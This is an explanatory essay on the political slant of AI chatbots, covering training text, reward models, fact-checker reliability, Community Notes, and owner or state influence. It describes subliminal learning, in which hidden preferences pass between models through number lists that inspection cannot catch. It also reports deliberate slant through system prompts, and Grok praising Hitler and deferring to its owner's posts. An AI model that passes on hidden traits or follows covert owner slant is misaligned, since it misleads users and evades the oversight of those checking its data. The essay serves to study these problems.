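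*From Constitutions to Control* provides more direct evidence that a left lean isn't inevitable. Its researchers changed how much a reward model valued liberal and conservative arguments, which moved three chatbots across a range of political positions comparable to that of existing models. The chatbots' harmfulness changed little, and their scores on a test of general knowledge stayed broadly stable. Current training methods may produce a left lean most easily, but developers can change it without making a model much more harmful or much less knowledgeable.

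### Learning politics from text

The text explanation has the best experimental support, because researchers have changed the text and watched the models' politics change. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: three from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets, and three from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They removed text that looked hateful, to test the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

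Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's side of the Political Compass. The largest change was in RoBERTa after training on left-wing Reddit posts. On a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian), it moved from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Longer training on more partisan text didn't push it to the extremes.

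Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, using the same PolitiFact labels for all of them. The left-trained detectors were stricter with right-wing sources and more lenient with left-wing ones such as CNN and *The New York Times*, while the right-trained detectors did the reverse. For example, both left-trained versions accepted a claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint that the dataset marked as false, and both right-trained versions accepted a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime. The original RoBERTa classified both claims correctly.

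Almost none of this showed in the detectors' overall accuracy, which was 88.8% for the original model, 87.8 to 88.6% for the left-trained versions and 86.0 to 86.5% for the right-trained ones. Training on the same truth labels produced detectors with similar scores but opposite blind spots, so it did not remove the politics the models had learned before. The left-trained versions may have scored slightly higher than the right-trained ones because right-wing text made the latter less accurate, or because PolitiFact's labels lean left.

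Newer evidence suggests that ordinary pretraining text has a similar effect. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions that training documents took on eight policy issues with the positions of models trained on them. The average correlation was 0.88, and most of the match was already there before fine-tuning. Of the pretraining collections they examined, the furthest left was the one used for Pythia, the model family that Fulay and colleagues tested. Inherited associations are therefore a plausible cause of the Fulay result. However, the correlation for Pythia was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers.

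Pretraining probably explains only part of chatbots' left lean, and two findings suggest that fine-tuning adds to it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that pretrained models' policy recommendations leaned left before any training as chatbots, but generally less than those of finished chatbots. Fulay and colleagues cite older research in which pretrained models started further to the right and moved left with fine-tuning.

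### Learning politics from manner

Part of that addition may come from raters who reward politeness rather than political views. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) examined voter survey questions that people tend to answer in a socially acceptable way. Wherever left-wing and right-wing respondents differed, the acceptable answer was closer to the left's, though sometimes only slightly. Raters who reward answers that sound considerate may therefore favor left-leaning ones without meaning to.

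The three existing reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested fit this explanation. All three had learned from preferences and leaned left, even on the death penalty, where the truth-trained models leaned right. But the two groups of models differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how much the raters contributed. The truth-trained models hadn't learned from raters or a helpful persona, so those can't easily explain their lean.

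The best evidence that models infer a political identity from seemingly harmless material comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose, and did not mention parties or politicians. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

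The copy trained on right-leaning economics moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the training examples never mentioned, and the left-leaning copy moved to the left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shifts outside economics were 0.19 and 0.17. Both copies did almost as well as before on a mathematics test, so a developer checking only their general ability would have missed the shifts. On ordinary survey questions, the shifts went in the same directions but were much smaller, and they were also smaller when the team repeated the experiment on Gemma 3.

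Even training on the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The original model may have been to the left of what Claude considered balanced, or explaining economics in terms of incentives and trade-offs may itself sound right-wing. The result contradicts the idea that factual training always moves models left. It also shows that curators can't predict a model's politics just from how balanced they meant the data to be.

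Practical material had similar effects. Fifty workplace answers, written in the style of a human-resources consultant concerned with discrimination, moved the model left by 0.15 on average. Graham and colleagues also rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content but adding talk of "pure" and "compromised" food. The model trained on the original answers became slightly more sceptical of dubious health claims, while the one trained on the rewritten answers became much more credulous and less willing to challenge users' dangerous delusions.

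This finding matters for truthfulness training because, in principle, a fact-checker could approve every sentence in a training set whose tone still makes the model less truthful on other subjects. Graham and colleagues think the model infers what sort of person would write such answers, then answers other questions as that person would. They haven't shown that this is the mechanism, but it fits the results better than deference to experts does, since food-safety experts would accept both sets of answers.

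The remaining explanation is that one side's claims have better support on some topics. This is hard to test with these experiments because none of them made sure that the political statements they compared were equally true. Researchers could start with pure value judgements, such as "the death penalty is wrong" and "murderers deserve to die". If truth-trained models still preferred one side's values, better evidence couldn't be the reason.

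### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, which is another way bias can spread. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. They published their main paper on it in *Nature* in 2026.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work and extended it to politicians. First, the experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love something, such as owls. Then they ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains more than correctly formatted numbers. Finally, they fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of these lists. When they ask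 the student about its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's favourite more than before. A control student that learns from an ordinary teacher's numbers doesn't change in the same way.

The effect was sometimes very large for politicians. In one version of Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a pro-Trump teacher named him in about 78%. The training also made Qwen decline fewer questions about politicians, down from an original 20 to 25%.

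Inspecting the numbers would probably not reveal the problem. For a teacher model with a preference for pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish its lists of numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits can also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text expresses the opposite attitude. A model with a political lean could therefore, in principle, pass on that lean by rewriting accurate news reports, even if it changed none of the facts.

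It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. A student that picks up a favourite politician has not necessarily picked up an ideology, although *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in a model from Mistral. In the original experiments, it also occurred only when the teacher and student shared a starting model or behaved very similarly. GPT-4 and Gemini, which wrote one of the Fulay datasets, are very different from Pythia, so subliminal learning probably doesn't explain that result.

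This concern is more realistic for a company that trains successive models from the same base. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers gave a model a preference for owls and then trained ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers the previous generation had produced. The tenth generation still had the preference.

Corrections for bias may not pass from one model to another as reliably. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of making models rely less on misleading patterns, then trained student models on the corrected models' outputs. Many of the students relied on the misleading patterns more than their teachers did. A developer who has corrected one model's political slant therefore also needs to test any models trained on its outputs.

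## Who can judge what is true when the judges have politics too?

No group of judges is free of politics, but a verdict deserves more trust when people who usually disagree reach it independently. Developers and researchers take truth labels from professional fact-checkers, companies that rate news sites, Wikipedia, academic experts and panels of ordinary people. Any of these sources can introduce bias by getting verdicts wrong or by choosing which claims to judge.

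### Which claims do fact-checkers choose?

The best-known criticism of fact-checkers comes from Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. They object that fact-checkers give one rating to statements containing several facts, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before anyone can know. They think these habits reflect an assumption that political facts are never open to interpretation, so a politician who disputes one must be lying. They also object that fact-checkers pick claims unsystematically, so the totals are a poor guide to each politician's honesty.

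A fact-checker's choice of which claims to check can bias the results even if every verdict is correct. Suppose two politicians each make 1,000 factual claims, of which 100 are false. A fact-checker checks 40 false and 10 true claims by the first politician, and 10 false and 10 true claims by the second. Among the checked claims, 80% of the first politician's are false and 50% of the second's, although the rate across all their claims is 10% for both.

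*Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) summarises the reply of the communication researcher Michelle Amazeen, who argued that fact-checking exists to inform people about particular claims, not to tell them "who lies most". This is a good defence of fact-checkers, but it doesn't help a developer who trains a model on thousands of their verdicts, because the model learns from the whole collection, including how often each politician's name appears next to "false".

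Some of the unevenness has little to do with politics. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) examined rumours about the 2022 American midterm elections and found a gap in how often fact-checkers covered each party's rumours. The gap shrank once the researchers accounted for the type of claim. Fact-checkers covered every rumour about improbable results but relatively few voter suppression rumours, which often rest on one person's story and are hard to disprove.

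Other researchers do see a political tilt. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) found that fact-checkers in the United States and India did not praise and criticise political figures equally. It attributes this to "inequity of coverage rather than a departure from truth". *FACTors* (2025) used a program to detect political leaning in fact-checkers' reports, and the program classified more organisations as left-leaning than right-leaning. However, the program isn't very accurate, and it judged the language of the reports rather than their verdicts.

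Nieminen and Sankari tested some of the other complaints on a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles. In 33% of them, PolitiFact had given a single rating to several claims, and in 11% it had rated something they considered uncheckable, such as a vague statement or a prediction. They still thought PolitiFact did well overall. But if a politician says an opponent is an ex-convict and an immigrant, and the label is "half true", a model trained on that label can't learn from it which claim is true.

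### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

Amazeen also argued that fact-checkers usually reach the same conclusions. Her rejoinder, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, criticises Uscinski and Butler for relying on anecdotes and offers a study of consistency instead. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from political advertisements in 2008 and 2012. The leading American fact-checkers agreed on 95 to 100% of them, depending on the year and which fact-checkers were compared.

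Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column in *Checking how fact-checkers check* and got a less favorable result. Only one in ten statements had ratings from both. The fact-checkers mostly agreed on outright truths and falsehoods, but less often on statements in between. Lim and Amazeen also measured agreement differently. Amazeen treated all grades of inaccuracy as the same, so "half true" and "false" would count as agreement, as the journalism institute Poynter (2017) explained.

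A much larger comparison came from Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They collected 11,639 articles from the website Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, and used software to find claims that both had checked. Of the 749 matches, 69.6% had identical ratings. The team then read the other 228 cases to see what had gone wrong:

| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
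|---|---|
| The two sites use different rating scales | 98 |
| They focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier, with less evidence | 13 |
| A real contradiction | 1 |

The contradiction concerned a column by the politician Ben Carson, which said that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American.

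One contradiction in 749 is impressive, though some of the 59 differences in focus could also matter to a reader. For example, Snopes rated a claim that Congress had given itself a 21% pay rise "false" because salaries hadn't changed, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because budgets for members' offices had gone up. The result also doesn't cover the roughly 93% of claims that only one of the two sites checked. Fact-checkers overlap more when they follow the same person. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the *Post* had covered 77.4% of the statements by Donald Trump that PolitiFact checked. The two agreed almost completely on whether the statements were true, but only moderately on how deceptive they were.

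Agreement falls when fact-checkers can't choose their own material. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three experienced fact-checkers to research 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out, many because they looked suspicious. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49.3% of the articles. Their more detailed accuracy scores correlated at an average of 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Allen and colleagues say people often train models on a single fact-checker's ratings as if they were the truth, and conclude that nobody should.

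In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. If ten fact-checkers have similar politics, even perfect agreement among them rules out carelessness but not bias. Comparing fact-checkers with different politics would be more useful, but it is becoming harder. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counts 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from 464 in 2024. *The Washington Post* has dropped its Fact Checker column. Among conservative outlets, The Daily Caller stopped updating its fact-checking site in 2025, and The Dispatch has published only one piece in its fact-check section since October 2025.

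### Ratings of news sites

Rating whole websites is much quicker than checking claims, so researchers and developers often use site ratings to filter text or sources. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agreed about which sites are better than others. They agreed less about particular sites, as these examples show (0 is the lowest quality and 1 the highest):

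| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| The New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Common Dreams, the progressive site that played down immigration's effect on wages, is fairly good by one rating and almost worthless by another. Its combined score is within 0.01 of Fox News's. Yet one of the six sets, a list of unreliable sites called the Iffy index, includes Fox News and not Common Dreams. A developer who used that list to filter training text would introduce a political tilt by removing Fox News and keeping Common Dreams.

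Combining the sets reduces the influence of any one rater's bias. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that biases common to all the sets would remain, which is also Uscinski's objection. They add that *The New York Times* can be fairly left-leaning while getting its facts right. A collection of only highly rated sites could therefore still lean to one side.

The fiercest dispute is over NewsGuard, the company whose false-claim tests appeared earlier. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard scores sites on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content, correct their errors and separate news from opinion, and classes any site scoring below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports that its ratings cover more than 35,000 sources and that AI providers use them, so one company's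 scores can affect which sources a chatbot relies on.

Conservative critics, among them the Media Research Center and Brendan Carr, the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets. In the examples that Lin and colleagues were allowed to publish, *The New York Times* scored 100, Fox News 57 and Breitbart 50. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same criteria to all sites and gives some left-leaning ones poor scores too. A lower average for one side could mean that the ratings are biased or that its outlets make more mistakes. To find out, reviewers would have to count errors in random articles from left-leaning and right-leaning sites, without knowing which site each came from, and check whether sites with similar error rates get similar scores.

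Nieman Lab describes a study that used a politically mixed audience, instead of expert ratings, as a sign of a site's quality. The researchers used browsing records from 6,890 Americans. But they tested the method against NewsGuard's ratings of 3,765 sites, so anyone who distrusts NewsGuard has little reason to accept the result.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide both what an article states and which outlets it may cite. Their "neutral point of view" policy requires articles to present significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. This guards against false balance, but editors must still decide which sources are reliable. In 2017, editors of the English Wikipedia decided that articles should generally not cite the *Daily Mail*, a right-leaning British newspaper. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities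 in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that a panel with equal weight for Republicans and Democrats rated the *Daily Mail* as relatively trustworthy. The editors may well know more about the newspaper's record than the panel did, but people who trust it will see their decision as political.

Researchers who have measured Wikipedia's slant mostly find a modest lean to the left. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared its articles on American politics with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress prefer. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but they were also longer, and the difference per word was very small. The gap was smaller for articles with many revisions. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), David Rozado used a language model to judge the tone of passages that mention public figures, and found it somewhat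 more negative for people on the right.

Neither method can distinguish bias from accurate reporting of unflattering facts. A politician convicted of a crime should have a more negative article than one who wasn't. The effect of revision is more informative, because the facts don't change with the number of edits. It suggests some of the lean comes from articles few people have argued over, so a model is probably safer relying on Wikipedia for a famous dispute than for an obscure one.

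Wikipedia's editors are also trying to keep AI-generated writing out of the text that AI systems learn from. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab, in March 2026 they banned text generated by language models from new and existing articles, although editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. Musk's rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, has AI write its articles.

### Experts

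Expert consensus works well as a standard for questions like whether vaccines cause autism, where the evidence is plentiful and experts in many countries have reached the same answer. It is riskier when experts have to decide what counts as "misleading". *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Sacha Altay and colleagues, 2023) covered 150 researchers who study the subject. About 85% placed themselves left of centre, about 5% slightly right of centre, and none further right.

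A field whose experts mostly share the same politics can still be right, but they may have no motive to look for mistakes that suit those politics. One useful test is whether experts ever reach conclusions that their own side dislikes. American economists are more often Democrats than Republicans, yet most of them oppose rent control, which is popular on the left. Their politics can't easily explain that consensus. A consensus that matches the experts' politics may be equally sound, but it needs other evidence to support it.

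### Panels of ordinary people

The organisers of a panel of ordinary people can choose its political balance. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022) describes a method in which researchers average Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of a news site separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. If the Democrats' average is 0.8 and the Republicans' is 0.2, the site scores 0.5, however many of each took part.

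Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues used such a panel in a 2024 paper in *Nature* to test the common complaint that social media companies punish conservatives for their politics. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) reports that the team randomly chose 9,000 Twitter users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half of the 9,000 had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

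The researchers then looked at which news sites these people had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and a panel of 970 Americans rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, the 20 most-shared in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. By either set of ratings, people in the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to Reason, the difference remained when the researchers used only the Republican panellists' ratings, which makes it hard to attribute to left-wing judges.

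The team found the same pattern in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, spanning 2016 to 2023. In one, which covered 16 countries, conservatives were more willing than liberals to share plainly false claims about COVID-19. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* later compared seven social media platforms and found that the further right a platform's news leaned, the lower its average quality.

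There are several reasons for caution. The panel rated sites rather than posts, and a poor site can publish a true story. People tend to distrust unfamiliar sites, as Allen and colleagues note, so a small but careful right-wing outlet would get a low score even from Republicans. People who post election hashtags aren't typical voters. Reason also points out that the losing side has more cause to share doubtful stories about an election, and that Democrats probably did so after 2016. The researchers concluded that unequal suspensions can't prove bias when behaviour is unequal too, but they didn't show that Twitter was neutral. The same reasoning applies to Grok's and Perplexity's harsher verdicts on Republican posts.

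Panels can also judge individual articles. Allen and colleagues showed 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening sentences of the 207 articles that the three fact-checkers had researched. Each person saw 20 articles. The researchers then drew politically balanced groups of different sizes and compared each group's average rating with the fact-checkers' average. It took eight people to agree with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another when the publisher's name was visible, and 12 when it was not. A group of ten cost about $0.90 per article.

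Larger groups did somewhat better. Given one article that most fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't, a group of 26 people who could see the publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 to 78% for the rest. Individual members were often wrong, but their mistakes partly cancelled out.

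The panel was half Republican and reached conclusions similar to the fact-checkers', which weakens the charge that fact-checkers' verdicts merely express left-wing politics. This agreement doesn't prove that the panel was right, because the standard was the fact-checkers' own opinion. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles, which could mean either that Democrats judged better or that they shared the fact-checkers' blind spots. The method also relies on the two sides being roughly equal in size. Allen and colleagues warn that where one group is much larger, an ordinary average could let a majority certify falsehoods about a minority.

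### How Community Notes looks for agreement

X's Community Notes system goes further than a balanced average. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X then runs a *bridging algorithm*, which looks for notes that people with different views both rate as helpful. It models each rating as a sum:

rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

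The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The algorithm calculates viewpoints as numbers from past ratings, without using anyone's party, so people who tend to approve of the same notes get similar numbers. When a rater and a note have matching viewpoints, the last part of the sum is positive and accounts for the rater's approval. The note term is the remaining approval, and X shows the note only if that term is high enough.

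Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes, giving 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". To keep the arithmetic simple, set the general average to 0.2, every rater term to 0, and the threshold for showing a note to 0.4. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
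| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Approval among all raters | 80% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For note A, the sum has to come to 1 for people on the left (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) and 0 for people on the right (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5). Note B gets 0.7 from both sides (0.2 + 0.5), so viewpoint explains none of its rating and the algorithm credits the full 0.5 to the note itself. Note A would win a simple vote because there are more left-leaning raters. The real algorithm also keeps every term close to zero until there are enough ratings to justify a larger value.

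Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used this system to test again for unequal sharing, this time without fact-checkers. They took 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred the politics of the people who wrote the posts, mainly from the accounts they followed. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note. Among posts whose note the algorithm accepted as helpful, they wrote 70%, or 2.3 for every Democratic post. With other ways of inferring politics, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1.

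The gap widened after rating, because raters accepted 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts and 6.8% of those on Democratic ones. If left-leaning users had been targeting Republicans out of bias, the algorithm should have rejected more of their notes and narrowed the gap. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap either, since Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts. The imbalance was greatest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with an accepted note, and smallest on the economy, at 64%. This is probably the best evidence so far that the asymmetry on X isn't just the result of left-leaning judges' bias, although it covers 18 months on one platform and only posts that someone wrote a note about.

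Community Notes has serious weaknesses as a source of truth labels. The algorithm accepted only 9% of the proposed notes, and a note often takes many hours to appear, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it. Notes are also least likely to appear where people are most divided. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts during the study, and 13 became visible. Some of the rest were presumably partisan attacks, but others may have been correct. In the example above, a true note about the 2020 election that everyone on the left and 10% of the right found helpful would have a note term of 0.35, so X wouldn't show it.

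People on both sides can also agree on something false, particularly about a foreign country or a technical subject. A developer who labeled posts with visible notes as false and all other posts as true would train a model to treat the most divisive falsehoods as facts.

AI may be able to write notes that more people accept. In *Supernotes* (2024), Soham De and colleagues used a language model to combine several proposed notes into many new versions, then used a second model, trained on past ratings, to pick the version most likely to appeal to people with different views. Participants compared the results with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the AI's version 75% of the time. They rated the notes for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, but those ratings don't show whether the notes were true. X began letting AI systems propose notes in 2025, with people still rating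 them. A system that writes for approval may learn to leave out facts that annoy one side, even the most important ones.

### Letting events decide

Some checks hardly need a judge. Anyone can compare a quotation with the transcript or redo a calculation. Anyone can also ask a model, in separate questions, how likely a claim is to be true and how likely it is to be false, and see whether the answers add up to 100%. These checks catch carelessness but little slant. Forecasts are more useful because the two sides can agree in advance on how to check them, for example against the official unemployment rate next December.

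The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many questions, forecasters get the best score by giving the probabilities they believe, so adjusting them to please a political party makes the score worse.

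Forecasts can also show which way a model leans. Suppose researchers ask about 100 events that would please the left and 100 that would please the right, and half of each kind happen. If the model's forecasts average 60% for the first group and 45% for the second, they are 10 points too high for the left and 5 points too low for the right. That 15-point gap would be suspicious but not conclusive, because with this many questions chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 7 points. Researchers would also need to spread the questions over different subjects and dates, because one election night can decide dozens of them at once.

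The same approach works on human experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on more than 80,000 forecasts that 284 experts had made over about two decades. Their accuracy depended much less on whether they were on the left or the right than on how they thought. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

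Somebody still has to choose the questions, and the answers may take years. More seriously, many political disputes are about causes, and a forecast can test a causal claim only if someone tries the policy. Congress never passed the 2021 bill for a $15 minimum wage, so we can't use later employment figures to check whether it would have eliminated 1.4 million jobs. Economists can compare states that raised their minimum wages with states that didn't, but they still have to judge which states are comparable.

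## What happens when an owner or a government sets the slant?

An owner can change a chatbot's answer to a political question overnight, but moving all its answers in the same direction is much harder. Governments can influence models too, by controlling developers, filling the web with state media or setting conditions on the models they buy.

*Deliberate slant* is slant that the people in charge of a model intend. In a single answer it can look exactly like accidental slant, but the remedy is different because an owner who ordered the slant, unlike a developer who finds an accidental one, has no reason to correct it. Disclosure also matters, because users can't allow for an instruction they don't know about. Gab advertises Arya as a conservative chatbot, so its users can take that into account.

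### Musk's changes to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't say who had made the change, but it started publishing Grok's system prompts.

In early July, xAI's published prompt for Grok included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction. It later blamed a code change that had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The company could change Grok's behaviour very quickly but couldn't predict the result, since it presumably wanted a blunter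 chatbot, not one that praised Hitler.

That month an X user also asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Brookings reports that Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk apologised for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", a subject Musk often raises. Neither answer is a checkable fact, so Musk had changed Grok's slant without making it measurably more or less accurate.

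Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of Grok's shift. But an overnight fix could also come from the system prompt.

An owner's views can affect answers without any instruction. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Simon Willison and other users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before giving its view on Israel and the Palestinians. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI then added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

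### How far did Grok move?

*The New York Times* put the same political questions to the May and July versions of Grok. According to Brookings, the answers moved right on more than half of them, especially those about government and the economy. In Brookings' own tests, Grok had moved clearly right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The later tests described above are also mixed. Grok leaned right on several issues in Sweden but left in *The Washington Post*'s test.

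One reason may be that owners tend to correct the answers that annoy them. Replacing "misinformation" with "fertility rates" changes one answer and leaves thousands of others as the training text shaped them. The two quizzes also cover different topics, so the same edits can affect one score much more than the other.

Two openly conservative chatbots had similar trouble. One of them, Gab's Arya, was the most right-wing model Brookings tested, on both quizzes. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot rated both parties 50 or declined. But when Brookings asked each question three times, Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it garbled some answers, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". In the Post's test, it gave mostly left-leaning arguments. Gab seems to have trained Arya to choose conservative options without changing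 how it writes about politics.

Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity and cites only a handful of outlets, all conservative in the examples Brookings describes. It still scored as liberal on the Political Compass and as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. Many of the sources it cited had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting and others on topics like education and the Chinese Communist Party. A restricted list of sources would probably matter more for questions about the news, where the model has to get its facts from the sources it finds.

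Owners can still do a lot to slant a model. The experiments with economics answers and reward models described earlier moved models' politics across many subjects, so Grok's uneven shift may reflect xAI's methods more than any limit. An owner who cares about only three or four subjects also doesn't need to shift the model's answers on the rest. A model slanted only on those subjects could score near the centre on a general political quiz and still mislead people about the owner's business or a war the owner cares about.

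Owners can also produce the source material. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared it with Wikipedia and found that many of its articles were close copies. Citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable were far more common in the rest than in Wikipedia. Those editors are curators too, and their judgement that the *Daily Mail* is unreliable is open to dispute. But Grokipedia also cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which is clearly unreliable.

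### Censorship at home, influence abroad

The Chinese government requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere more than 100 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The difference shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that it was caused by censorship rather than a general lack of ability.

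Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models from several regions describe thousands of political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with where the developer was based and with the language of the request. This is evidence that models reflect the societies they come from, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the differences, because developers in different countries also use different training text and human raters.

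State influence can also cross borders. A study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China (reported in Fortune, 2026). Work by Hannah Waight and colleagues suggests how this happens. They found large amounts of state-written material in open collections of Chinese text, and commercial models could complete distinctive propaganda phrases from memory. When the team gave an open model extra training on state media, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This last experiment matters most because it shows that the propaganda itself can cause the change, without the Chinese government having any access to the company that built the model.

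### Who will a chatbot criticise?

The largest recent test of this kind is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta set up the board to review the company's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026 the board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

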